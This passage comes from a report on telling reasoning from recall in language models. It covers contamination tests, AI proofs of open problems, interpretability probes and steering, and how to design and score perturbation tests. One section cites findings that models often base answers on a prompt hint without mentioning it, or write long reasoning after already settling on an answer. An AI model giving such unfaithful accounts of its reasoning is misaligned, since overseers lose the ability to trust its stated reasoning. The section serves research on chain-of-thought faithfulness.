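In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Other researchers had reported that this training raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues then reproduced this gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

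If random rewards worked because Qwen was already strong at mathematics, they should also help with new problems. So the researchers generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with five or ten steps, and gave partial credit during training for coming close to answers such as 8586.00036544592. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. The researchers concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500.

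The comparison with arithmetic is not strong evidence of this, because Qwen's starting score depended heavily on the prompt format. It scored 50.6% in the standard chat format and 72.2% without it, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

They also explain that this training method strengthens answers the model already considers very likely, even when the rewards are random. A model may be confident because it remembers the answer or because the problem is easy for it. Ten-step arithmetic with long decimals is neither familiar nor easy, so new competition problems that are as easy for Qwen as those in MATH-500 would separate the two explanations better.

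### Problems newer than the model

Researchers can rule out direct recall without inspecting the training data by testing models on new problems. The best-known early test of this kind is GSM1k, a set of problems written to compare with GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that contamination is one cause.

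The leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy on the new problems, and even the models with the largest losses could solve many of them. So by 2024, contamination had raised some GSM8K scores by a few points but could not explain most of what the models could do.

Contests supply new problems every year, but the new problems may be harder or easier than the previous year's. Wu and colleagues collected AIME results that show how much this difference in difficulty matters. Each figure is the average of 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, without the chat format.

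| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 0.4% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by more than half from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, and Llama's fell from 5.4% to almost nothing. Qwen may have memorised some of the 2024 problems, but the Llama base model could not reproduce the rest of any 2024 problem when given the first 60%. The 2025 problems may have been harder for small models.

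The result also depends on how the model produces its answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave only its single most likely answer to each problem, it solved four problems from 2024 and five from 2025. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so these figures are weak evidence for or against recall.

A fairer test would include a model released before both contests. If its score fell on the newer contest as much as the score of a model released between the two, difficulty would explain the drop. If only the later model's score fell, the likely cause would be that model's exposure to the older contest.

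Even a perfectly matched new problem may resemble old ones, since most contest problems can be solved with standard techniques. A good score on a new contest therefore rules out recall of the answers, but not recall of methods. Success is harder to explain by recall when the problems differ more from anything published, as with GPT-6 Astra's success on altered versions of newly published laws in SCIGAME.

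### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems have no known answer, unlike contest problems, whose setters know the answers before the contest begins. In late 2026, AI produced proofs for two of the most famous open problems.

On December 2, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space. For example, rotating ordinary space about an axis moves most points but keeps the axis where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional relative of ordinary space with complex coordinates, must keep some smaller closed subspace within itself. Claude built an operator that does not, so the answer is no. The proof is only five pages long, according to Antipov (2026) in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

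Counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem were already known for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces, so a model could have recited one of those. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, rules this out by confirming that the formal version of the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. Three separate proof-checking programs accepted the formal version. An internal Claude research model is credited with the work, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

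The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a statement about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified that the proof is correct. They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. Alpöge supplied some of the guiding ideas, so this proof is weaker evidence than the operator of what a model can do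 alone.

No proof of either result existed for a model to recall. Claude could have guessed the answers, since most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis was true and the question about operators was yes-or-no, but it could not have guessed a complete proof that passes every check. These results therefore refute the claim that language models only recite stored answers.

The argument depends on the problems having been open, and some were not. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. The models may have found those 14 independently, or they may have recalled them. Earlier solutions to the other 18 may still turn up in obscure papers. That is far less likely for the Riemann hypothesis,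 since a proof would have been famous.

Recall of methods surely played a part in the new proofs, as it does in the work of human mathematicians. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that failed but produced a related result. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The work drew on decades of earlier research, as Anthropic notes, but Claude still had to find an unpublished combination of ideas.

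A single proof refutes the claim that models never reason, but it does not show how often they reason correctly. Companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list those they fail, so the success rate on open problems is unknown. Mathematicians can also discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes the proof checker. In most perturbation tests, a model gets one attempt at each problem and no checker.

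A model can therefore contribute to a famous proof and still be unreliable on an easy problem with a changed rule. For instance, publicly available Claude models lost count of long rows of identical items and did worse on MemoReason's invented passages.

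## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

In the Reds–Blues game, a model could reach the same wrong answer by reciting the known score or by adding up the usual basket values. To investigate the process behind an answer, researchers can examine the model's internals or its written reasoning.

Researchers can study how a model reasons by reading its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out, or by reading its activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the activations are the long lists of numbers, one list per token, that each layer passes to the next. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the activations, such as the score so far.

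A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change those activations during a run and see whether the answer changes. Altering the model's internal total halfway through a game should change the final score if the model is adding up the points, but should make little difference if it is reciting a memorized answer. Outside researchers can run this test only on open models, so most of the evidence comes from small ones.

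### Where a harmless edit does its damage

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and altered GSM8K problems with the same answers. They replaced the names in 341 pairs and rewrote the numbers in the other 336, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the altered version.

| Model | Failed after new names | Failed after new number format | Failed, all pairs | Fixed by copying activations | Repaired by steering |
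|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

These failure rates are surprisingly high given that new names had little effect in GSM-Symbolic. Part of the difference is that Han and colleagues count flips in only one direction, whereas GSM-Symbolic reports net changes in accuracy.

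The effect of number formats is harder to explain. Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in that group, and at most 36.9% of the same problems after edits as small as "5 dollars". Perhaps the models more often included a unit in their answers and the marking program rejected it. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show whether this happened.

To find where the two versions diverged, the researchers translated each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the predictions first differed at layer 9.1 on average for failed pairs and 11.6 for the others. The other two models showed the same pattern, but it was weak. Given one failed pair and one other pair, the layer where the predictions first differed would identify the failed one only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure of how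 steadily the difference grew from layer to layer did better for Mistral, at 68%.

Han and colleagues then ran altered problems while copying in activations from the original run, one layer at a time. This fixed most of the Llama failures they tried and almost none of the other models' failures. In each layer, they also switched off either the attention component, which moves information between tokens, or the component that processes each token separately. From these results they classed Llama's failures as "localized", Mistral's as "distributed" and Qwen's as "entangled". Distributed and entangled failures can't be traced to a single layer, and they differ from each other in which component matters more.

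The evidence for a localised type is strong, but the evidence for separating the other two types is weak. Switching off attention fixed 27 of Mistral's 60 failures and switching off the other component fixed 21, while for Qwen the figures were 24 and 29. Some of these fixes may also be due to chance, because the researchers tried every layer and a model nearly undecided between two answers might change its answer after almost any disturbance.

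They tried to repair the failures by steering, which here means adding the average difference between activations on the original and altered problems while the model runs. Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, as the classification predicted, but with three models there was a one-in-three chance of that happening anyway. About 88% of Llama's failures remained. Retraining a few selected layers did no better, and directly editing some of Qwen's weights (the numbers learned in training) made its results slightly worse.

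These methods locate a failure but don't explain it. A failure could be localised whether the model no longer recognised a memorised problem or misread "5 dollars".

Renaming can also cause internal changes that help a model solve the problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on block-stacking puzzles with disguised action names. As the model wrote its chain of thought, its activations for each action gradually came to represent the action's role in the puzzle. Inserting these later activations early in its reasoning raised the model's accuracy, so the adaptation helped produce correct answers.

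### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. They recorded the activations of small models from four families at the end of each question, then calculated

direction = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on recall questions.

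A typical reasoning question asks for (5 + 2) × 3, and a typical recall question asks for the capital of the United States. A question's position along the direction separated the two groups across subjects and in both English and Chinese. It also correlated strongly (0.84 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B) with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle.

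Pushing activations towards reasoning raised Llama's GSM8K score from 49.0% to 53.1%, while the other three models gained 0.8 to 1.6 points. Pushing activations towards recall helped with recall questions. Without this change, Llama reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency would travel at a quarter of the original speed. With it, Llama correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

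Hong and colleagues also compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic. Pushing the activations towards recall lowered scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a slight push raised them a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and solved some of it from memory. However, the altered problems may be harder, and any disturbance may lower scores more on harder problems. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would test this.

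*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model receives more training. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two sets with 99.75% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the activations. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the direction may largely reflect the vocabulary of mathematics.

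Nabi then examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A newly calculated direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees. A tester who reused the old direction could therefore misread the retrained model. Nabi did not intervene on the activations, so the study does not show whether the model's way of solving problems had also changed.

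For perturbation tests, the larger difficulty is that both studies compare different types of question. The direction might not separate a memorised mathematics problem from a new one, because both are mathematics problems. A better comparison would use memorised and new problems of the same type, such as the knights-and-knaves puzzles on which Xie and colleagues trained their models.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed components of OLMo-2-7B's weights that matter little for most text, on the theory that the model uses them for particular memorised passages. Word-for-word recitation of memorised passages from its training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% on mathematics.

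One GSM8K problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same steps before and after it was edited, reaching 20 + 80 + 160 both times. The original model correctly added these to get 260, but the edited model added them incorrectly and answered 220.

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact arithmetic needs specialised weights. If it had memorised them, a single solution could combine a reasoned method with recalled arithmetic, so it would be misleading to label the whole solution as either reasoned or recalled.

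### Keeping count in writing

Activations can also help explain why long inputs cause errors when there is nothing to recall. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hid up to 20 short records about cities in long passages and asked models to count them. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without written reasoning fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but long passages with many records remained difficult.

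The researchers looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When the models answered without written reasoning, they drew on all the records at once. The activations at each record contained a rough count of the records so far, but the activations for neighbouring counts overlapped. With ten records, a classifier identified the correct count from Qwen's activations only 46% of the time. When Qwen listed the records in its chain of thought, it looked up one record at a time, and the classifier was right 98% of the time. This difference somewhat overstates the benefit of written lists, because the researchers chose lists with numbered items, so the count was already in the text.

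An intervention on unnumbered lists is better evidence of an internal counter. Shan and colleagues copied the activations from one list item into the item before it. If a model relied on these activations, copying the fourth item's into the third should make it skip the fourth record and list the fifth. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers copied an item's own activations back into place, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so twice. But the copied activations also contained information about the record, so the models may have looked for whatever came after that record instead of following a count.

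The final answer came from the written list. Once a list was complete, erasing the activations for the original records left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the activations for the list reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. A list may help here because each city record is distinct, unlike the letters in Dai and Fan's rows.

### Recognising a famous function

The chain of thought sometimes shows recall directly. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, gave three Claude models a search problem. A hidden function turned a few inputs into a score, and the model had 120 tries in total to find the highest score. The five functions used were standard tests for search methods, so their formulas and best inputs are widely published.

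The researchers disguised the problem by reordering the inputs, reversing some of their scales, stretching them unevenly and rescaling the score. This moved the best inputs, so a model could no longer find them just by remembering where they were. The table shows how far the best result fell short of the maximum, averaged over five runs in which the model tried one set of inputs at a time. The last column is for Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method that uses no language model.

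| Function (number of inputs) | Claude Opus 5, plain | Claude Opus 5, disguised | Standard method, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | 0.0000004 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | 0.000002 | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| Ackley (5) | 0 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 0 | 8.4 | 20.3 |

In their chains of thought, the models often identified the function by name from the scores. On the plain versions, the remaining shortfall tended to drop by several orders of magnitude around that point. On the disguised versions, it fell much more slowly after the model named the function, though recognising the Branin function still helped. The standard method did about as well on both versions, so the disguise had not simply made the search harder.

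The perfect scores on Ackley and Rastrigin may not reflect recall, because the best value of every input in the plain versions is exactly 0.5, the middle of its range, which a model might try without recognising the function. Hartmann-6 is better evidence of recall because its best inputs are irregular numbers such as 0.2017 and 0.4769. However, nearly all of the shortfall on the disguised version of Hartmann-6 must have come from one of the five runs, because the standard error of the result is as large as the average.

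Claude Opus 5 also beat the standard method on all five disguised functions, so it could search well when it could not recall the answer. Recognising a function from a few scores takes some inference too. The timing leaves a little doubt about cause and effect, since a model may be more likely to name a function when it is already close to the maximum. Telling the model the function's name in only some runs would measure the effect of recall more directly.

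### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A chain of thought that never mentions a remembered answer is much weaker evidence that the model worked the answer out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information can take from a problem to an answer. It can pass through the written steps, as it did in the counting experiment, or bypass them while they still look plausible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

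In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settle on an answer. They trained probes to predict the final answer from activations partway through the chain of thought. They also had another model read the same unfinished text and report which answer, if any, the text had reached.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before it was evident in the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, but only 30% on the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On those questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its activations and its text at about the same pace, while GPT-OSS-120B's could still be predicted somewhat earlier from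 its activations.

Models changed course in writing, such as by going back to correct a step, almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially. Written doubts therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, even though a model may write a long and confident explanation after it has already settled on an answer.

A model that reaches an answer early may not have recalled it, because it can do some calculation in its layers before it writes anything. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models reached the answer earlier on the same questions and suggest that this is because larger models know more, but greater skill at unwritten calculation could have the same effect. Running the probes on pairs of original and altered problems would help to distinguish recall from calculation. If the original answer appeared in the activations at the start of an altered problem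 and was then replaced by the new one, the model would have recalled the old answer and corrected it, which would not show in its final score.

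## How to design a fair perturbation

Testers often change more than they intend to. In the basketball test, for example, the one-point rule also lowered the true totals, and the shuffled games were longer. A tester can prevent most of these problems before running any model.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| List the rival explanations and choose a change for which they predict different answers | Collecting failures that fit every explanation |
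| Choose the versions without looking at which ones models fail | Creating a gap by selection |
| Compute the new answer with a program | Marking right answers wrong |
| Keep the difficulty equal, or measure it | Mistaking a harder problem for a less familiar one |
| Make one change at a time, then combine changes | Blaming the wrong change |
| Add a control edit and a plain rerun | Mistaking ordinary variation for an effect |
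| Add a comprehension check | Mistaking a misunderstood rule for an ignored one |
| Have people solve the altered problem | Blaming the model for an ambiguous or impossible question |
| Inspect the text that the model received | Reporting the effect of an edit that never reached it |
| Keep some versions unpublished | Testing a model on problems it has trained on |

### A parking problem built from scratch

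Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model follows the tariff in the problem or falls back on how car parks usually charge. This is the original problem:

> A car park charges $8 an hour in the daytime and $3 an hour in the evening. An unfinished hour costs as much as a full hour. Nora parks for 2 hours 40 minutes in the daytime on Monday and for 5 hours 50 minutes in the evening on Tuesday. How much does she pay in total?

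Nora pays for 3 daytime hours and 6 evening hours, or $42. The altered version changes the second sentence to "An unfinished hour costs nothing." She now pays for 2 daytime hours and 5 evening hours, or $31.

| What the model does with the altered version | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the new tariff | 2 × 8 + 5 × 3 | $31 |
| Ignores the change | 3 × 8 + 6 × 3 | $42 |
| Applies the change to the daytime stay only | 2 × 8 + 6 × 3 | $34 |
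| Applies the change to the evening stay only | 3 × 8 + 5 × 3 | $39 |
| Follows the new tariff but forgets to carry the ten in 16 + 15 | 16 + 15, added wrongly | $21 |

The two hourly rates have to differ, or two different mistakes would give the same answer. If both rates were $3, a model would answer $24 whether it applied the change to only one stay or added the stays together first, to get 8 hours 30 minutes, and then dropped the unfinished hour.

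Two mistakes can also cancel out. With rates of $6 and $4 and stays of 2 hours 40 minutes and 6 hours 50 minutes, the correct answer is $36. A model that ignored the change would get 18 + 28 = 46, but if it also failed to carry the ten, it would answer $36 and pass. A program can check every version of a template and discard those where such a coincidence occurs.

Some ambiguity remains because a model that rounds each stay to the nearest hour also answers $42. The tester would have to read the model's working to notice the rounding.

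An answer of $42 also doesn't show whether the model recalled the original answer or applied the usual tariff instead of the new one. Changing the stays to 6 hours 40 minutes in the daytime and 2 hours 50 minutes in the evening distinguishes these errors. Nora then pays $54 under the new tariff, while a model that applies the usual tariff answers $65 and one that recalls the original answer still gives $42.

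To check comprehension, the tester can ask in a separate prompt what a daytime stay of 1 hour 10 minutes costs. The answer is $8 under the new tariff and $16 under the old one. A model that answers $8 on this check but $42 on the main problem interpreted the new rule correctly but failed to use it. Wu and colleagues' checks for base 9 and the rearranged chessboard had the same purpose.

### Keeping the difficulty equal

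Both versions of the parking problem contain the same numbers and require two multiplications and an addition with a carry. Both state how the car park treats an unfinished hour. If only the altered version stated this rule, it would be longer and have an extra instruction.

Tests that need new numbers are harder to balance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that GSM-Symbolic's altered problems tend to have larger numbers than the originals. For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits, so each extra digit adds about one to the total. When they controlled for this total, half of the significant changes in accuracy lost significance.

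If a change makes a problem harder, human solvers can help measure how much harder. Hong and colleagues had three undergraduates solve altered problems on paper, time themselves and note whether each problem took more steps than the original.

| Change in accuracy from the original problems | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that added steps | −4.8 points | −44.0 points |
| Edits that did not add steps | −1.6 points | −31.6 points |

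The extra steps therefore explain only a small part of the models' losses. But the 44 kinds of edit all started from the same few problems, and some required something quite different from the original, such as an equation instead of a number. A task can be easy for a student and still be unlike anything a model was trained on, so these losses don't measure recall.

### Control edits, reruns and combined changes

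The best control edit changes the same part of the problem as the real edit. For the parking problem, the tester could reword the second sentence as "An unfinished hour costs the same as a complete one", which leaves the answer at $42. If a model fails this version as often as the one with the new tariff, the new rule probably did not cause the failures.

The tester should also run the original problem again, because two outputs can differ through the system's randomness alone (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*).

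Average accuracy can barely change even when a control edit changes many individual answers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes harmless edits to text and previews some results on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Replacing words with commonly confused ones, such as "of" with "off", hardly changed any model's average accuracy, but it changed about fifty of each model's answers, or roughly 4% of the 1,172 questions. If a new rule also changed 4% of answers, a tester would have no reason to attribute those changes to the rule.

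*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different kinds of harmless edit had largely equivalent effects, so a few controls may be enough. But the kind of edit does matter for some models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found that the small model phi4-mini did much worse when problems had spelling mistakes but still did well when they had irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern.

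Once the tester knows the effect of each change alone, combining them can show whether one makes the other worse. Suppose a model solves 95% of the original parking problems, 90% with the new tariff and 93% with a page of padding. If the effects added up, it would solve 88% with both. A score of 70% would suggest that padding makes the model more likely to fail to apply the new tariff, and many answers of $42 would support that explanation.

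The order in which a program applies combined edits can also change the result. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", but deleting the space first gives "Helloworld". The tester should therefore record the order.

These comparisons are meaningless if the edit never reaches the model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found this problem in their own tests of safety benchmarks. One edit was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program built its prompts without reading the new labels. On two benchmarks, every supposedly altered prompt was identical to the original. An earlier check missed this because it examined the output of a different program. A model tested this way would seem perfectly robust, so the tester should compare the exact original and edited prompts that the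 model received.

### Keeping a long text consistent

The parking problem has only one sentence to change, but in longer texts, such as MemoReason's Wikipedia passages, many details depend on one another. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for their templates that keep totals correct and dates in order. The rules also keep a fixed gap between dates when one event happens "a year after" another, and keep a year within the century the text mentions. A person's invented nationality must also match the invented country.

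A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and limits, chooses all the numbers and years together. It avoids repeating values across the ten versions of a text. The answer key is a formula that uses these values, so the correct answer changes with the text.

The method is labor-intensive. Annotation took about 200 hours, or two hours per text, even with an AI model writing the first drafts. A short word problem would usually need only a formula and a few limits on the numbers.

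### Edits made by programs and edits written by models

Tran's tool has a catalogue of 68 edits, including a control that leaves the text unchanged, and it applies one edit at a time. Fixed programs make most of the edits, such as typing errors, extra spaces and changes of number format. These programs always produce the same result from the same text and settings, so different research teams can run the same test. A language model writes the paraphrases and some other edits, and its output can differ each time.

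Model-written edits can sound more natural than those made by a fixed program, but they may also change the meaning. Tran had another model judge whether edited texts kept their meaning. In one printed example, the judge accepted an edit that changed a question beginning "What is the capital of France" to one beginning "Why did the capital of France". Tran prints only the start of the new question, but "Paris" is unlikely to be a good answer to it. The evaluation used only six source texts, so it gives little evidence of how often such errors occur.

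Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 write their altered problems and then filter out the bad ones. People checked the problems that passed and found that only 33% were correct as written, 36% needed minor rewording, and 31% had serious errors or did not meet the criteria. People also had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, drafted for MemoReason, which suggests that human review was still necessary in 2026.

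Golsefid relied on automatic checks instead. A language model altered the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, conflicting instructions and changes that make the question unanswerable. A program checked that the important numbers remained, and for most kinds of edit, language models judged whether the meaning was unchanged. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. The checks rejected about a fifth of the candidates, but that doesn't show how many faulty problems got through. Golsefid recommends having people check a sample.

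The levels are based on what the generator produced rather than what Golsefid asked for, since a model told to make a drastic change may make a mild one. For most kinds of edit, the measure is

severity = 1 − 2*M*/*T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Two identical texts score 0, and two with nothing in common score 1.

Severity is useful for comparing mild and heavy paraphrases, but it does not measure difficulty. The new parking tariff has low severity because it changes only a few words, while a page of padding has high severity but leaves the answer the same. Averaging over all kinds of edit can also mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, but it still did well with even the heaviest paraphrasing, typing errors and padding. Golsefid attributes the drop mainly to questions with impossible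 premises, which appeared only at that level.

A good compromise is to let a program choose the change and compute the answer, let a model smooth the wording if necessary, and have people solve the altered problem. The tester should do this before seeing any scores, to avoid favouring versions that make a model fail. Chen and colleagues favoured such versions in their reordering test.

Natural wording and strict control can still conflict. Golikov and colleagues' reversed letters and text grids did not change the mathematics, but they also tested whether a model could decode unusual text. A free paraphrase avoids that problem but may change the vocabulary, sentence order and length at once. Strict control matters more for a test of recall, provided people can easily read the result. Natural variation is more useful for predicting how a model will handle real users' messages.

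### When the right response is to give no figure

A tester can also alter a problem so that it no longer has an answer. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) did this with 91 cases about US income tax. In one, Alice earns $39,212 and files separately from her husband, Bob, so she owes $6,621. One altered version leaves out her income. Another keeps it but adds that the couple file jointly, which contradicts the original filing status. The prompt included an instruction to return "null" if the facts did not determine the tax.

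The table shows the four models that did well on the original cases. The last column comes from a separate prompt in which the model only had to check the facts.

| Model | Fact missing: no figure | Fact missing: original answer | Contradiction: no figure | Contradiction: original answer | Contradiction found when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
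| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 0.9% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

When the models repeated the original answer to a contradictory problem, they were probably choosing one of the two conflicting statements and calculating from it. Recall of a published benchmark is a less likely explanation, because the models almost never gave the original answer when a fact was missing. Some may even have calculated from the added statement, since any figure within 10% of the original answer counted as the same.

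The last column works like a comprehension check. The models could usually find the contradiction when asked to look for one, so most of their failures came from not checking the facts before calculating.

The contradictory sentences came from a fixed table, and a model rewrote only the surrounding text. Even so, a late review removed eight cases that had no real conflict, such as one stating that a couple "file separately" and do "not file jointly". Some of the remaining conflicts are debatable. For example, a taxpayer can have a child but no dependents, because a child must meet age and support tests to count as a dependent. The four models reported a contradiction in 30% to 59% of the cases about dependents and in 95% to 97% of those about joint and separate filing.

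The original cases were not perfectly clear either. When asked to check them, the six models in the study reported a missing fact 80% of the time, often because a case omitted details such as age or itemised deductions. People should therefore check the original problems as well as the altered ones.

In Golsefid's test, the four models recognised 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked essential information. Three of them recognised only 7% to 8% of the questions with an impossible premise, while phi4-mini recognised 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged refusals, though it did not prevent them when information was missing. The models may also have treated the impossible premise as hypothetical and calculated an answer, as a pupil might in a school exercise. Testing people on the same questions would show whether this is a reasonable reading.

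### Keeping some versions unpublished

Other researchers can check a published test, but developers may also collect it as training text. Tighidet and colleagues added a canary to their data. This marker helps developers find the data and exclude it from training, but only if they look for the marker. The templates can also produce new texts if the old ones leak.

Changing the numbers in a problem protects against a model recalling the answer, but not the method. A model that has trained on enough parking problems where unfinished hours are free will have practised that rule, so the tester should also keep some of the changed rules private. If a later model improves on the published rules but not on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned from the published test.

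## How to score the results

An answer to the parking problem is either right or wrong, but a basketball total can also be nearly right. A model's score may depend heavily on how much credit the tester gives for close totals.

### Answers that are nearly right

Suppose five teams each make 60 baskets, worth 110 points per team under the usual rules, and a new rule makes every basket worth 1 point. The correct total for each team is then 60. The table shows how three invented models score on these five totals.

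| Model and its answers | Exact match | Average absolute error | Error relative to ignoring the rule | Discounted cumulative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60, 60, 60, 60, 110 | 80% | 10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B: 50, 70, 50, 70, 50 | 0% | 10 | 0.2 | 0% |
| C: 58, 62, 58, 62, 58 | 0% | 2 | 0.04 | 80% |

Exact match is the ordinary accuracy score:

exact match = answers that are exactly right / all answers.

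It gives B and C the same score, although C is never more than 2 points off. The second measure takes the size of the mistakes into account:

average absolute error = sum of |answer − correct answer| / number of answers.

A and B tie on this average because a single large mistake can dominate it, even though A followed the new rule four times out of five and B never found a correct total.

An error of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how far off a model would be if it ignored the new rule. The third measure makes that comparison:

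relative error = average absolute error / average error from ignoring the change.

Ignoring the rule here produces an error of 50 points per team, so A and B score 10/50 = 0.2. In the real basketball test, it would produce an error of about 47 points, so GPT-4's relative error is 0.3 and Llama-2's is 1.8.

A relative error of 1 does not prove that a model ignored the rule, because answers of 110 and 10 are both 50 points from the correct answer of 60. To show whether an answer is too high or too low, a tester can calculate (answer − correct answer) / (answer if the change is ignored − correct answer) for each problem. This gives 1 for an answer of 110 and −1 for an answer of 10. Neither version works for problems where ignoring the change still gives the correct answer, such as a swap between players who scored the same, because the calculation would divide by zero.

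Hu and colleagues introduced discounted cumulative accuracy because exact match seemed too strict for basketball totals. The tester chooses a tolerance *T*, and an answer that is off by *t* points earns 1 − *t*/*T*, or nothing if it is off by more than *T*. If *pₜ* is the share of answers that are off by exactly *t* points, then

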